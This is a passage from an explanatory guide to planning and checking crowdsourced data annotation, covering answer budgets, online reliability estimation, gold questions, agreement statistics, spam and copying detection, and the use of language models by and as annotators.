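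| Dataset | Score | Total answers | Answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media comments | Match with the most common label | 2,500 | 1 |
| Social media comments | Match with the spread of labels | 1,000 | 20 |
| Chatbot conversations | Match with the most common label | 5,000 | 40 |
| Chatbot conversations | Match with the spread of labels | 1,000 | 100 |

The budgets in the table account for each annotator answering many items. When the researchers ignored this for the social media comments, 500 answers seemed enough for the first score instead of 2,500. An organizer who treats 20 answers from one person as 20 independent opinions will buy too few answers.

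Even when the goal is to measure how opinions vary, spreading the budget over more items can work better than concentrating it on fewer. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how a whole panel would answer from a few of its members' answers. Spreading those answers over all the items beat concentrating them on some at all 15 budgets tested. On three datasets of emotions in conversation, the second additional answer improved the predictions only about a third as much as the first.

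### Letting a model answer the easy items

A classifier can also reduce the number of answers to fewer than one per item on average. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) trains a classifier during labeling and uses its prediction as the prior for each picture, as Raykar and colleagues do. The program then asks people only about pictures whose current label is still too likely to be wrong, so nobody looks at a picture if the classifier is confident enough.

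This method reached 80% accuracy on 125,689 pictures from 100 classes with 0.35 answers per picture, about 44,000 in total. An earlier system with a classifier needed 2.7 times as many answers, and the same procedure without a classifier needed 6.7 times as many. The annotators were simulated from the error patterns of 67 real workers. The method reached 91% accuracy in a small test with people, using half as many answers as the earlier system.

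The main danger is a feedback loop. If the classifier labels white foxes as dogs with high confidence, the program stops sending them to people, and the wrong labels become training data for the next round. Sending people a random sample of the high-confidence cases would reveal such errors.

Language models now do this work without being trained on the task first. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model labels every item, a second pass estimates which labels are wrong, and people correct those. If the model is right 85% of the time, the ideal human budget is 15% of the items, which is enough only if the second pass finds every error. It missed some, which made the classifiers trained on the labels slightly less accurate. Adding a 10% buffer to the human budget nearly eliminated this loss on four of six datasets and reduced it on the other two.

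### A worked budget

Suppose an organizer can pay for 12,000 answers from 60 annotators and wants to train a classifier that recognizes spam reviews, then compare several versions of it. The reviews are free, and about half are spam.

| Purpose | Reviews | Answers per review | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Training, first pass | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Training, doubtful reviews | 1,000 | 2 more | 2,000 |
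| Test set | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |

The organizer runs the pilot first and assigns all the reviews at random, about 200 answers per person. If random pairs of annotators agree 58% of the time, their average accuracy is about 70%, and the plan can go ahead. If the pilot shows 95% accuracy, the 2,000 answers planned for doubtful reviews are better used on new reviews. If it shows 55%, clearer instructions or different annotators will probably help more than extra answers.

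After the first pass, the organizer trains a classifier with the method of Khetan and colleagues and buys two more answers for each of the 1,000 reviews whose labels remain least certain. The organizer collects only one answer for each test review because the test set is used to rank the versions. If reviews were expensive to obtain, it would be better to collect three to five answers for every review.

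A language model could replace much of the first pass. The organizer can test the model on the pilot reviews, but the pilot's majority labels are only 83.7% accurate, so a model with 90% accuracy would match them on 77% of reviews. Even after correcting for the errors in those labels, an estimate of the model's accuracy from 200 reviews has a standard error of more than four percentage points, which is one reason for a generous buffer.

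Suppose the model is right on 5,400 of the 6,000 training reviews, and a second pass flags 1,200, including 500 of its 600 errors. Having one annotator recheck everything would make the labels worse, since an annotator is right 70% of the time and the model 90%. But on the flagged reviews the model is right only 58% of the time. If three people vote on each of these, about 941 of the 1,200 labels will be right instead of 700. That brings the whole training set to 94% accuracy for 3,600 answers, less than half of the 8,000 in the original plan. The flagged reviews may be harder for people too, so the organizer should check the annotators' accuracy on a few of them before paying for the rest.

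## Estimating reliability and choosing whom to ask as answers arrive

A batch method identifies a careless annotator only after the organizer has paid for all the answers. An online method, which updates its estimates as each answer arrives, lets the organizer stop sending work to that annotator after a few dozen answers. It can also show when a careful annotator has become careless and which items need more answers.

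Stopping early can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time, and the organizer asks about each item until one of two labels leads by three votes. This labels 92.7% of items correctly, using an average of 6.4 answers per item. A majority vote with a fixed number of annotators needs 11 answers per item to reach 92.2%.

### Keeping score with running counts

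Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2019), in *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification*, present an online method for questions with two possible answers, called SBIC. It keeps the current odds of the two labels for every item and one accuracy for every annotator. When an annotator answers, the method estimates their accuracy as

*p* = (*S* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*),

where *n* is the number of answers they have given, *S* is the sum of the probabilities that those answers are right, and *a* and *b* are the imaginary right and wrong answers of a Beta prior. It then multiplies the odds of the label they chose by *p*/(1 − *p*), as in a weighted vote.

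For example, let *a* be 2 and *b* be 1, and take an annotator whose seven answers have probabilities adding up to 5.8. Her estimated accuracy is 7.8/10, or 0.78. She then labels a photograph "fox" when earlier answers gave a 0.6 probability that it shows a fox. The method adds 0.6 to *S* and 1 to *n*, so her estimated accuracy falls to 8.4/11, or 0.76. Her vote multiplies the odds of a fox by 3.2, from 1.5 to 4.8, which raises the probability to 0.83.

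These counts are only as accurate as the method's current estimates of the labels. If the first two people to label a picture of a fox are both new and both say "dog", the probability of a dog rises to 0.76 under the same prior. If the third newcomer is an expert who says "fox", her count of right answers rises by only 0.24. Her estimated accuracy starts at 0.56, and the probability of a dog falls only to 0.71.

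SBIC can undo part of this damage. Whenever the expert answers again, the method recalculates *S* from the latest probabilities for all her items, so she gets more credit if later annotators also called the picture a fox. But it never changes the weight of a vote already cast. If the first two people turn out to be spammers, their votes for "dog" keep their original weight, whereas EM would reduce it.

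The result therefore depends on the order in which answers arrive. A slower version, Sorted SBIC, runs a separate calculation for each item and processes that item's answers last, when more evidence is available about the people who gave them.

### Comparison with batch EM

Manino and colleagues compared both versions with majority vote and EM on five datasets. The table shows the percentage of labels each method got wrong.

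| Dataset | Answers per item | Majority vote | Batch EM | Fast SBIC | Sorted SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 39 | 24.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 | 29.8 |
| Ducks | 40 | 30.6 | 41.2 | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| RTE | 10 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| TEMP | 10 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| TREC | 3 | 25.7 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 23.9 |

Fast SBIC, the basic version, was within two points of EM on four datasets and slightly better on three. It trailed EM most on TREC, where annotators averaged only 12 answers each. In simulations it ran about as fast as majority vote, while EM took far longer.

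Majority vote beat both methods on three datasets, so the choice of model can matter more than whether the method is online or batch. The EM in this comparison gave each annotator a single accuracy, while EM with full confusion matrices got only 11.1% of the same bird labels wrong in the earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

An online method can also decide which item to ask about next. Uncertainty sampling gives the next available annotator the item whose label is least certain. Manino and colleagues simulated 1,000 items and annotators who averaged 57% accuracy and gave ten answers each. Uncertainty sampling greatly reduced the errors of every method they tested, but EM benefited less. With so few answers from each annotator, EM's accuracy estimates were biased, which probably led it to choose the wrong items. Its error stopped falling beyond 40 answers per item.

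The paper's formulas suggest that if all annotators are known to be 70% accurate and errors are already rare, one answer placed by uncertainty sampling reduces the error about as much as four answers spread evenly. That would cut the bill by about three quarters. This is compatible with the proof by Karger and colleagues that adaptive assignment improves the worst case by at most a constant factor, because four is a constant.

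### Following people who change

SBIC assumes that each person's accuracy stays the same. If someone gets 90% of 500 answers right and then starts guessing between two classes, their accuracy estimated from a plain running count is still 86% after 50 guesses.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, let old evidence fade. Their method tracks the precision of each estimate, which is roughly the number of answers behind it. After each answer, the new precision is

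λ′ = ζλ + λₙ,

where λ is the old precision, λₙ is the precision of the new evidence and ζ is a decay factor, set to 0.98. If every answer has a precision of 1, the total levels off at 50, and each new answer moves the estimate about 2% of the way toward itself. The estimate for the person who started guessing would fall to about 65% after 50 guesses. The drawback is that the estimate for someone who is steadily right 90% of the time always keeps a standard error of about three percentage points.

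In the test, eight simulated trainers told a program learning a small version of Pac-Man whether its moves were right. The trainers were right between 20% and 90% of the time, and each commented on about a fifth of the moves. The estimates converged on the true values, and the program did better than when it assumed that every trainer was right 80% of the time. In separate runs with one trainer, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80%.

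The game's score gave the method independent evidence about which moves were good, which helps it tell an adversarial trainer from a reliable one. Comparisons alone cannot do this. But no trainer's accuracy changed during the test, so the test doesn't show how well the fading works.

### Choosing the item and the annotator together

*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes the full problem as choosing an annotator and a query at every step, when annotators may get tired and charge different amounts. Most methods solve a simpler version of this problem.

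*Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds* (Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin, 2012) presents CrowdSense, an algorithm that predicts a crowd's majority vote by collecting votes from only some of its members. Each annotator's score is (*a* + *K*)/(*c* + 2*K*), where *c* is the number of answers they have given, *a* is the number of those that agreed with the weighted vote, and *K* is a smoothing parameter. For each item, CrowdSense first collects votes from the two highest-scoring annotators and one other chosen at random. It then keeps adding the annotator with the next-highest score as long as that person's vote could bring the result close to a tie.

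For instance, two people with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 vote yes, and a third with 0.6 votes no, for a total of 1.1. The next-best annotator has a score of 0.75. A "no" from that person would reduce the total to 0.35, or about 0.09 per voter. If the organizer has set the threshold at 0.1, the program asks that annotator. If the answer is yes, the total becomes 1.85. A "no" from a fifth person with a score of 0.7 would reduce it only to 1.15, or 0.23 per voter, so the program stops.

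Ertekin and colleagues point out that if two people are equally good but one happens to make more mistakes early on, the program may rarely choose that person again. Smoothing reduces this risk by keeping early scores close together. With *K* = 10, someone who was right on their only answer scores 0.52, while someone who was right on 99 of 100 answers scores 0.91. Accuracy was lower without smoothing, even though the program collected more answers. Accuracy was also lower when a third top scorer replaced the random annotator.

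On all four datasets tested, CrowdSense was more accurate for the same cost than IEThresh, a method that favors annotators who might turn out to be good. IEThresh scores each agreement as 1 and each disagreement as −1, then ranks annotators by the upper end of a confidence interval for their average score. Starting with four items on which the whole crowd had voted helped CrowdSense but could make IEThresh much worse. An annotator who matched the crowd on all four has no variation in their scores, so their interval ends at 1. If another annotator matched it on only two, their 95% interval ends at about 1.8, so IEThresh would ask them first even though they were probably guessing.

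For rankings, *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) chooses the pair of items and the annotator together. It uses the Crowd-BT model and updates its estimates of the rewards and the annotator's faithfulness after every answer. For each combination of pair and annotator, the method computes how each possible answer would change the ranking, then picks the combination with the largest expected gain in Kendall's tau.

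The method evaluates only the effect of the next answer, so it can undervalue weaker annotators. Suppose the current order of a pair has a 60% probability of being right. An answer from an annotator who is right 90% of the time on this pair would raise the expected accuracy to 90%. An answer from one who is right 60% of the time would not raise it, because their disagreement would only make the two orders equally likely. Answers from several such annotators could still improve the ranking when combined.

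Waiting for one answer before sending the next question is slow, so organizers often work in rounds. In *Dynamic Task Allocation for Crowdsourcing Settings*, Zhou, Cabreros and Singh (2016) assigned half the budget at random and used the results to decide who should answer which of the remaining questions. In simulations with 1,000 annotators and 100 questions, this produced fewer errors than random assignment when the budget was small. With about 20 answers per question, both approaches were highly accurate. Assigning the whole second half at once, instead of re-estimating after each round, sometimes did worse than assigning it at random.

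### Why a noisier annotator can tell more

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the rule of always asking the most reliable person available, using four simulated annotators who were experts on different parts of a control task. Choosing the annotator with the highest rationality for each query, instead of a random one, raised the average reward from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole and from 259 to 890 for walking. Each average covers only five runs, and the pole results varied widely. The program was also given every annotator's expertise on every query, which would not be available with real people.

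Some comparisons had no good judge because they paired behavior from different areas of expertise. Comparing clips that were more similar raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the pole score to 580, possibly because comparing very similar clips gives little information.

A less rational annotator can be more informative than a more rational one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows this for programs that must estimate how much better one item is than another. If an annotator with a rationality of 1 picks A over B in 73 of 100 trials, the estimated gap in reward is about 1, with a standard error of 0.23. A nearly perfect annotator picks A every time whether the gap is 1 or 3, so the answers show which item is better but not by how much.

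This table shows roughly how many answers it takes to estimate a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.2.

| Rationality | Picks the better item | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 127 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 57 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5,500 |

The best annotator for this gap has a rationality of about 2.4. For a gap half as large, the best rationality is twice as high. If the organizer needs only the order of the two items, the most rational annotator is always best.

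Barnett and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing whom to ask. The program keeps a probability for each possible set of rewards. Given a pair of items, it calculates how each of the two possible answers from each annotator would change these probabilities, and how much squared error in the rewards to expect afterwards. It then asks the annotator whose answer is expected to leave the smallest error.

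They tested the rule on a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 annotators, whose rationality values were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The program had to learn how much cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options mattered. In runs of 100 questions, repeated with 100 different sets of preferences, the rule led to more accurate reward estimates than always asking the most rational annotator or picking annotators at random. It selected highly rational annotators at first, whose answers showed which features were good or bad, and less rational ones later, whose answers showed how much each feature mattered.

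The rule assumes that every annotator's rationality is constant and already known, since comparisons alone cannot separate it from the size of the gap.

### Asking or acting

Barnett and colleagues' program only learns, but a recommender also has to make recommendations, and it is not helping its user while it asks questions. Freedman and colleagues (2023, revised 2026) describe this problem as a hidden utility bandit. In a bandit problem, a program, called the agent, repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In a hidden utility bandit, the agent also does not see the payoffs it receives.

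In their main example, the agent recommends conferences to a student. Each conference publishes a different mixture of application, benchmark and theory papers, and each type of paper has a relevance to the student. The agent knows neither the mixtures nor the relevance scores. It does know the rationality of three professors and what it costs to ask them. Every day it does one of two things:

- **Act.** It recommends a conference and sees which type of paper the student gets. The paper's relevance counts toward the agent's total, but the agent does not see it.
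- **Ask.** It chooses a professor, who compares two types of paper picked at random. The agent sees the answer and pays the fee, and the student gets no paper that day.

The goal is the highest total relevance after fees, with each day counting slightly less than the day before.

Which conference is better depends on the size of the gaps in relevance between paper types. In one version, application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The first conference has 80% application and 20% theory papers, so its average relevance is 6.6. The second has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers had a relevance of 6 instead, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better, although the three types would still rank in the same order.

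Whether to ask depends on how much the answer could improve later recommendations. Suppose the agent considers 6 and 8 equally likely, and each day counts 1% less than the one before. Always recommending the first conference is worth 580 in total. If one question could show which is correct, asking it first would raise the total to 584. If it took two questions, asking them would lower the total to 578, so the agent should not ask.

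Active teacher selection (ATS) makes this choice by planning several steps ahead:

1. The agent assigns a probability to every combination of relevance scores and conference mixtures on a fixed grid.
2. It simulates many possible futures for each available action. To estimate what happens beyond the last simulated step, it assumes that it will keep recommending whichever conference then looks best.
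3. It takes the action with the highest average value.
4. It updates the probabilities with what it sees, and plans again.

ATS plans ahead, so it can assign value to a question that is useful only in combination with later ones. It can also weigh a cheap, noisy annotator against an expensive, accurate one. When Freedman and colleagues raised the professors' fees, the agent asked less often and took longer to find the best conference, but its overall performance fell only slightly.

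### How active teacher selection performed

Freedman and colleagues tested ATS on 20 recommendation tasks, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. They compared it with random choice and with three fixed schedules. The schedules mixed random recommendations with questions for 50, 100 or 200 steps, then kept recommending the conference that looked best. ATS earned the highest average reward and learned the most accurate relevance scores. It picked the best conference about as well as the two longer schedules did.

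This doesn't show that choosing when to ask is better than following a schedule. The three professors had rationalities of 0, 0.01 and 50, and the schedules used answers only from the one with 0.01. Even when two types of paper differed by 7 points in relevance, this professor picked the more relevant one only 51.7% of the time. A fixed schedule that asked the professor with a rationality of 50 would have been a fairer comparison.

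The choice of professors also left little opportunity to benefit from noisier annotators. The best professor would prefer application papers to benchmark papers whether the application papers' relevance was 6 or 8. The middle one would do so 50.25% of the time at a relevance of 6 and 50.75% at 8, and distinguishing these rates takes about 40,000 answers. A professor with a rationality of 1 would do so 73% of the time at 6 and 95% at 8, but none was available.

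In another comparison, ATS chose when to ask but got a random professor each time, and it usually failed to identify the best conference. Two of the three professors were useless or nearly so, so this result shows the value of avoiding bad annotators more than the value of choosing among good ones.

They also applied the method to a simulated trial of two COVID-19 vaccines. The "annotators" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory test, in increasing order of accuracy and cost. ATS identified the better vaccine with few tests. However, a method that never tested anyone and gave each patient a vaccine or nothing at random received slightly more reward. Freedman and colleagues attribute this to the price of testing, but most of the loss probably came from turns spent testing instead of treating. The laboratory test had a fee of 0.31, while a random treatment yielded an average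 reward of about 6.1. In a real trial, doctors can test one patient and still vaccinate another. The score also didn't include any reward for finding out which vaccine worked, which was one of the trial's two goals.

ATS has been tried only on small problems because it has to track probabilities for whole sets of rewards. Using it with a neural network as the reward model would require approximations that Freedman and colleagues leave to future work.

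### Estimating rationality first

ATS needs to know each annotator's rationality. Freedman and colleagues estimate it by asking everyone to compare the same two items, when the organizer already knows which is better. If an annotator picks the worse item with probability *P*, then

log(1/*P* − 1) = β × (the gap in reward).

Someone who picks the worse item 27% of the time gets a value of 1, and someone who does so 12% of the time gets 2. The organizer can conclude that the second person is twice as rational as the first without knowing the gap, but needs to know it to work out how rational each person is in absolute terms. As with vote weights, the estimate needs smoothing when there are few answers.

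In 100 simulations with two annotators, whose true rationalities were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. Freedman and colleagues call this accurate. It is accurate enough to tell a random annotator from a competent one, but not to tell a rationality of 0.8 from a rationality of 1.

### Biases from adaptive collection

Adaptive collection can permanently exclude good annotators who happen to make mistakes early. If an organizer drops everyone who gets fewer than three of their first five answers right, about 6% of annotators with 80% accuracy will be dropped. They then give no more answers that could correct the mistake. The same rule keeps 68% of annotators with 60% accuracy. Smoothing the accuracy estimates helps, as does sending some queries to people with low scores.

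People can also look unreliable because of the items they receive. Suppose everyone is right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones. Someone whose items are 80% easy will be right 89% of the time, while someone whose items are 80% hard will be right 71% of the time. Uncertainty sampling creates such differences because annotators who join late get the items that earlier annotators disagreed on. It also makes the crowd appear to disagree more than it does, since disputed items collect the most answers. Comparing people on randomly assigned items avoids both problems.

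Freedman and colleagues warn that rationality estimates may be related to seniority, education or cultural background, so an adaptive system could query some groups too rarely. A group with a different opinion is especially at risk, because a reliability model can count its dissent as error. The system then queries that group less, which gives the majority's view even more weight. Freedman and colleagues suggest constraining how queries are divided among groups and regularly checking the estimates for demographic bias.

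An organizer can reserve part of the budget for random assignment. With 12,000 answers and 60 annotators, reserving a tenth gives each person 20 answers. If the right answers are known, the estimate of each person's accuracy has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to identify a spammer but not to detect a small difference in skill. The average accuracy of a group of 15 people has a standard error of about two points, or somewhat more if its members differ in skill.

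## Checking annotators and the finished result

A reliability model compares annotators with one another, so it can miss a mistake that most of them make. Finding such mistakes requires outside information, such as gold questions, whose answers are already known. An organizer can prepare these questions before annotation begins.

### Gold questions

Organizers use gold questions as an entrance quiz or mix them into the real work. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) cites a common recommendation that gold questions make up 10% to 20% of all questions. Its own gold questions included some with the correct answer "yes" and some with "no", so nobody could pass by always answering "yes".

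Suppose an annotator gets 16 of 20 gold questions right. The best single estimate of their accuracy is 80%, but 20 answers leave a lot of room for luck. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2013), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, use the Wilson interval:

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *s* is the share of right answers, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *s* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, this gives (0.896 ± 0.200)/1.192, or 58% to 92%. The annotator may be excellent or, if the questions have two options, not much better than random guessing. Getting 80 of 100 right narrows the range to 71% to 87%.

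A fixed pass mark does not account for this uncertainty. In the study *SemStyle* (2018), the platform CrowdFlower required annotators to score at least 70%. On a test of 20 questions with two options each, that rule would reject 9% of annotators whose true accuracy is 80%. It would admit 25% of those whose true accuracy is 60% and 6% of those who guess.

More gold questions give better estimates but use up answers that could have gone to real items. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the balance for numerical estimates such as prices, where each annotator tends to guess too high or too low by a fixed amount. If everyone gives *m* answers, *k* of them to gold questions, and the organizer uses only the gold questions to correct each person's bias, the expected squared error is proportional to

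(1 + 1/*k*) / (*m* − *k*).

For 100 answers, the best *k* is nine, close to the square root of 100. The error is then 22% higher than if the organizer had known the biases without asking any gold questions. With one gold question, or with fifty, the error is about twice what it would be with known biases. A method that also learns from the answers to real items needs fewer gold questions, but it can do badly if its model of the annotators is wrong.

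Nine questions may be enough to improve an average, but they are too few for deciding whether to pay or dismiss an annotator. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) suggests using a few tens of questions, up to a hundred, when tying pay to performance.

Gold questions stop working once annotators can recognize them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that gold questions drawn from a small pool come up repeatedly and workers flag them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that workers can also work together to identify gold questions and answer only those carefully.

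*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) reports that some workers' answers suggested they were using the video files' metadata to work out what the organizers expected. Replacing the gold questions with ones that lacked this clue led to the rejection of 38.8% of submissions and changed the study's result. A lightly compressed video had scored 1.9 points worse than the original with the old questions, but scored only 0.1 points worse with the new ones, which fits the theory that viewers cannot see compression that light.

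Gold questions are also misleading when they are easier than the real work, and the usual way of choosing them makes this likely. *SemStyle* picked clear examples, revised or removed some that workers kept getting wrong, and added items on which all three annotators had agreed. Suppose an annotator is right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones, and half the real items are hard. This person would score 95% on easy gold questions but only 80% on the real work. It is better to draw items at random from the real work, have experts label them, and drop only those on which the experts cannot agree.

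### Agreement statistics

Where several people answer the same items, the organizer can measure how far they agree beyond chance. Here are two annotators' invented verdicts on 100 comments:

| | B says "toxic" | B says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "toxic" | 20 | 5 |
| A says "fine" | 10 | 65 |

They agree on 85 comments. But A says "toxic" 25% of the time and B 30%, so if they answered without looking they would still agree on 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 60%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that they fill:

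κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.625.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa compares two annotators who have labeled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators, and gaps in the table:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

The observed disagreement is the average difference between two answers to the same item, and the expected disagreement is the average difference between two answers drawn from the whole table. For class labels, the difference is 0 or 1. For ratings, it can be the squared distance, so ratings of 1 and 5 differ sixteen times as much as ratings of 4 and 5. On the 100 comments, alpha is 0.626, almost the same as kappa.

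Both statistics fall when one class is rare. In the earlier X-ray example, 2% of pictures show a disease and two careful annotators are each right 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of pictures, but chance agreement is 79.5%, so kappa is only 0.12. An alternative called Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives the same pair 0.77. However, AC1 also gives a perfect 1 to two people who answer "healthy" every time. When a class is rare, it is safer to report separately how often annotators agree on that class.

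Annotators can agree closely and still be wrong. Two people who always pick the longer of two chatbot answers have a kappa of 1, even if the longer answer is better only half the time.

The same problem affects reviews of finished labels. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and each reviewer approves 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. Two independent approvals raise the chance to 95%. But if the label marks the longer answer as better, and reviewers approve 90% of such labels whether the labels are right or wrong, the chance stays at 70% no matter how many reviewers approve.

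*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) jointly tracks the probability that a label is right and the probability that a shared bias is present. The program can then request a fresh label or an expert's ruling instead of another review. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the combined penalty for checks and errors by 4.65% on average, compared with tracking the two probabilities separately. The gain is small, and the method requires knowing in advance how each bias affects the answers.

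### Signs of spam and copying

Answer time is the most popular warning sign, but it is a weak one. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) recruited 674 workers to answer questions about videos. Time spent had a correlation of 0.227 with recall (the share of true items workers found) and 0.036 with precision (the share of their positive answers that were right). Time is mainly useful for catching answers that arrive faster than anyone could have read the question.

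Position habits are easier to test for. If the organizer shuffles the sides, an annotator without a habit picks the left about half the time, with a standard error of five percentage points over 100 comparisons. Someone who picks it 65 times is three standard errors from half. About one in 300 annotators without a habit will land that far off in either direction by chance, so in a large crowd such a result justifies a closer look but not withholding pay.

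A more general test is whether the answers depend on the item. Suppose an annotator answers "toxic" for 30% of 200 comments whose trusted label is "toxic", and for 28% of 200 others. The difference is well within chance, so the answers carry almost no information. This test also catches people who nearly always choose the most common class, like the spammers in Phrase Detectives. Joglekar and colleagues note that spammers tend to do a lot of work to maximize their income, so the most prolific annotators are worth checking first.

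Comparing annotators' wrong answers can reveal copying. Two independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, and who spread their errors evenly, give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 1.3% of questions, or an average of 0.4 matches over 30 gold questions. Five matches suggest copying, unless many other people chose the same wrong answers. Network addresses can provide further evidence. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their participants on Mechanical Turk, and none on Prolific, came from closely related addresses.

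### Annotators who use a language model

In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries came from a language model. An off-the-shelf detector recognized only six of ten summaries the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. A classifier trained on human and ChatGPT summaries from the same task was right 97% to 99% of the time, but few organizers can build one for every task. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found that asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so roughly halved model use from about 30%.

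The newest estimate is far lower and is the first based on direct observation of the behavior. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their work records. The workers had help from ChatGPT on 1.0% of their 712,930 submissions up to February 2026, and this share did not detectably increase over more than three years. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

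Having annotators click instead of write protects against AI use less than one might expect, because 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions. For 60 of the AI-assisted submissions, the instructions had visibly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. Researchers paid for all of them.

The 1% figure may be too high or too low. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which may raise it, but the study could not detect the use of other chatbots, which three quarters of the sample also used. The figure comes from one well-run platform and averages over many kinds of task, so it is compatible with much higher rates on summaries.

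Fully automated participants are a separate problem, and the evidence on them conflicts. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere, and found that differences between platforms in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents did. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detector had caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and flagged none of 124 completed by people. But Prolific built the detector, funded the study and has not let outsiders test the tool.

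*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants across seven platforms failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been careless humans, so these rates don't directly measure how many participants were AI agents.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when few submissions involve a model. Suppose 1% of 10,000 submissions do, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2.4% of the rest. It flags 90 assisted submissions and 238 unassisted ones. An organizer should therefore collect evidence about a person over many submissions before acting. This also suits the finding that a few workers account for most of the model use.

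Xu and Malkin identified suspected users mainly by whether they both copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. Mouse clicks did not separate this group from the others. Fast completion was not a useful sign either, since the suspected users took a median of 607 seconds and the others 372. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk backfired, as 29% of the answers were then useless or off-topic.

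Gold questions still caught many of the people suspected of using a model. Only 67% of this group passed a multiple-choice comprehension check that current chatbots answer correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The suspected users probably used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest. Gold questions may become less effective, since *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that AI agents now pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

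### Language models as annotators

Many organizers now use models openly. A model then becomes one more column in the table, with its own confusion matrix and no presumption that it is right. Several models bring less new information than their number suggests. Kohli's figure of about two independent voters for nine models comes from a formula used in survey statistics. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation φ, they are worth

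*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18, and at that correlation no number of models can exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, where independent errors would have produced about 0.02%. "Wrong" here means different from the majority of 100 people, so some of the items may simply be ambiguous. But the models were worth only 2.67 judges even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

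Dawid-Skene could not correct this. It scored 70.7% on one dataset, where majority vote scored 72.0%, and 89.5% on another, where majority vote scored 88.7%. On three of four datasets, the best single model beat every method of combining the models, but finding that model requires trusted labels.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between models that were individually more accurate. In Kohli's panel, the three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of model built for grading. Possible causes include training on similar data and reading instructions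 too literally, but the study could not separate them.

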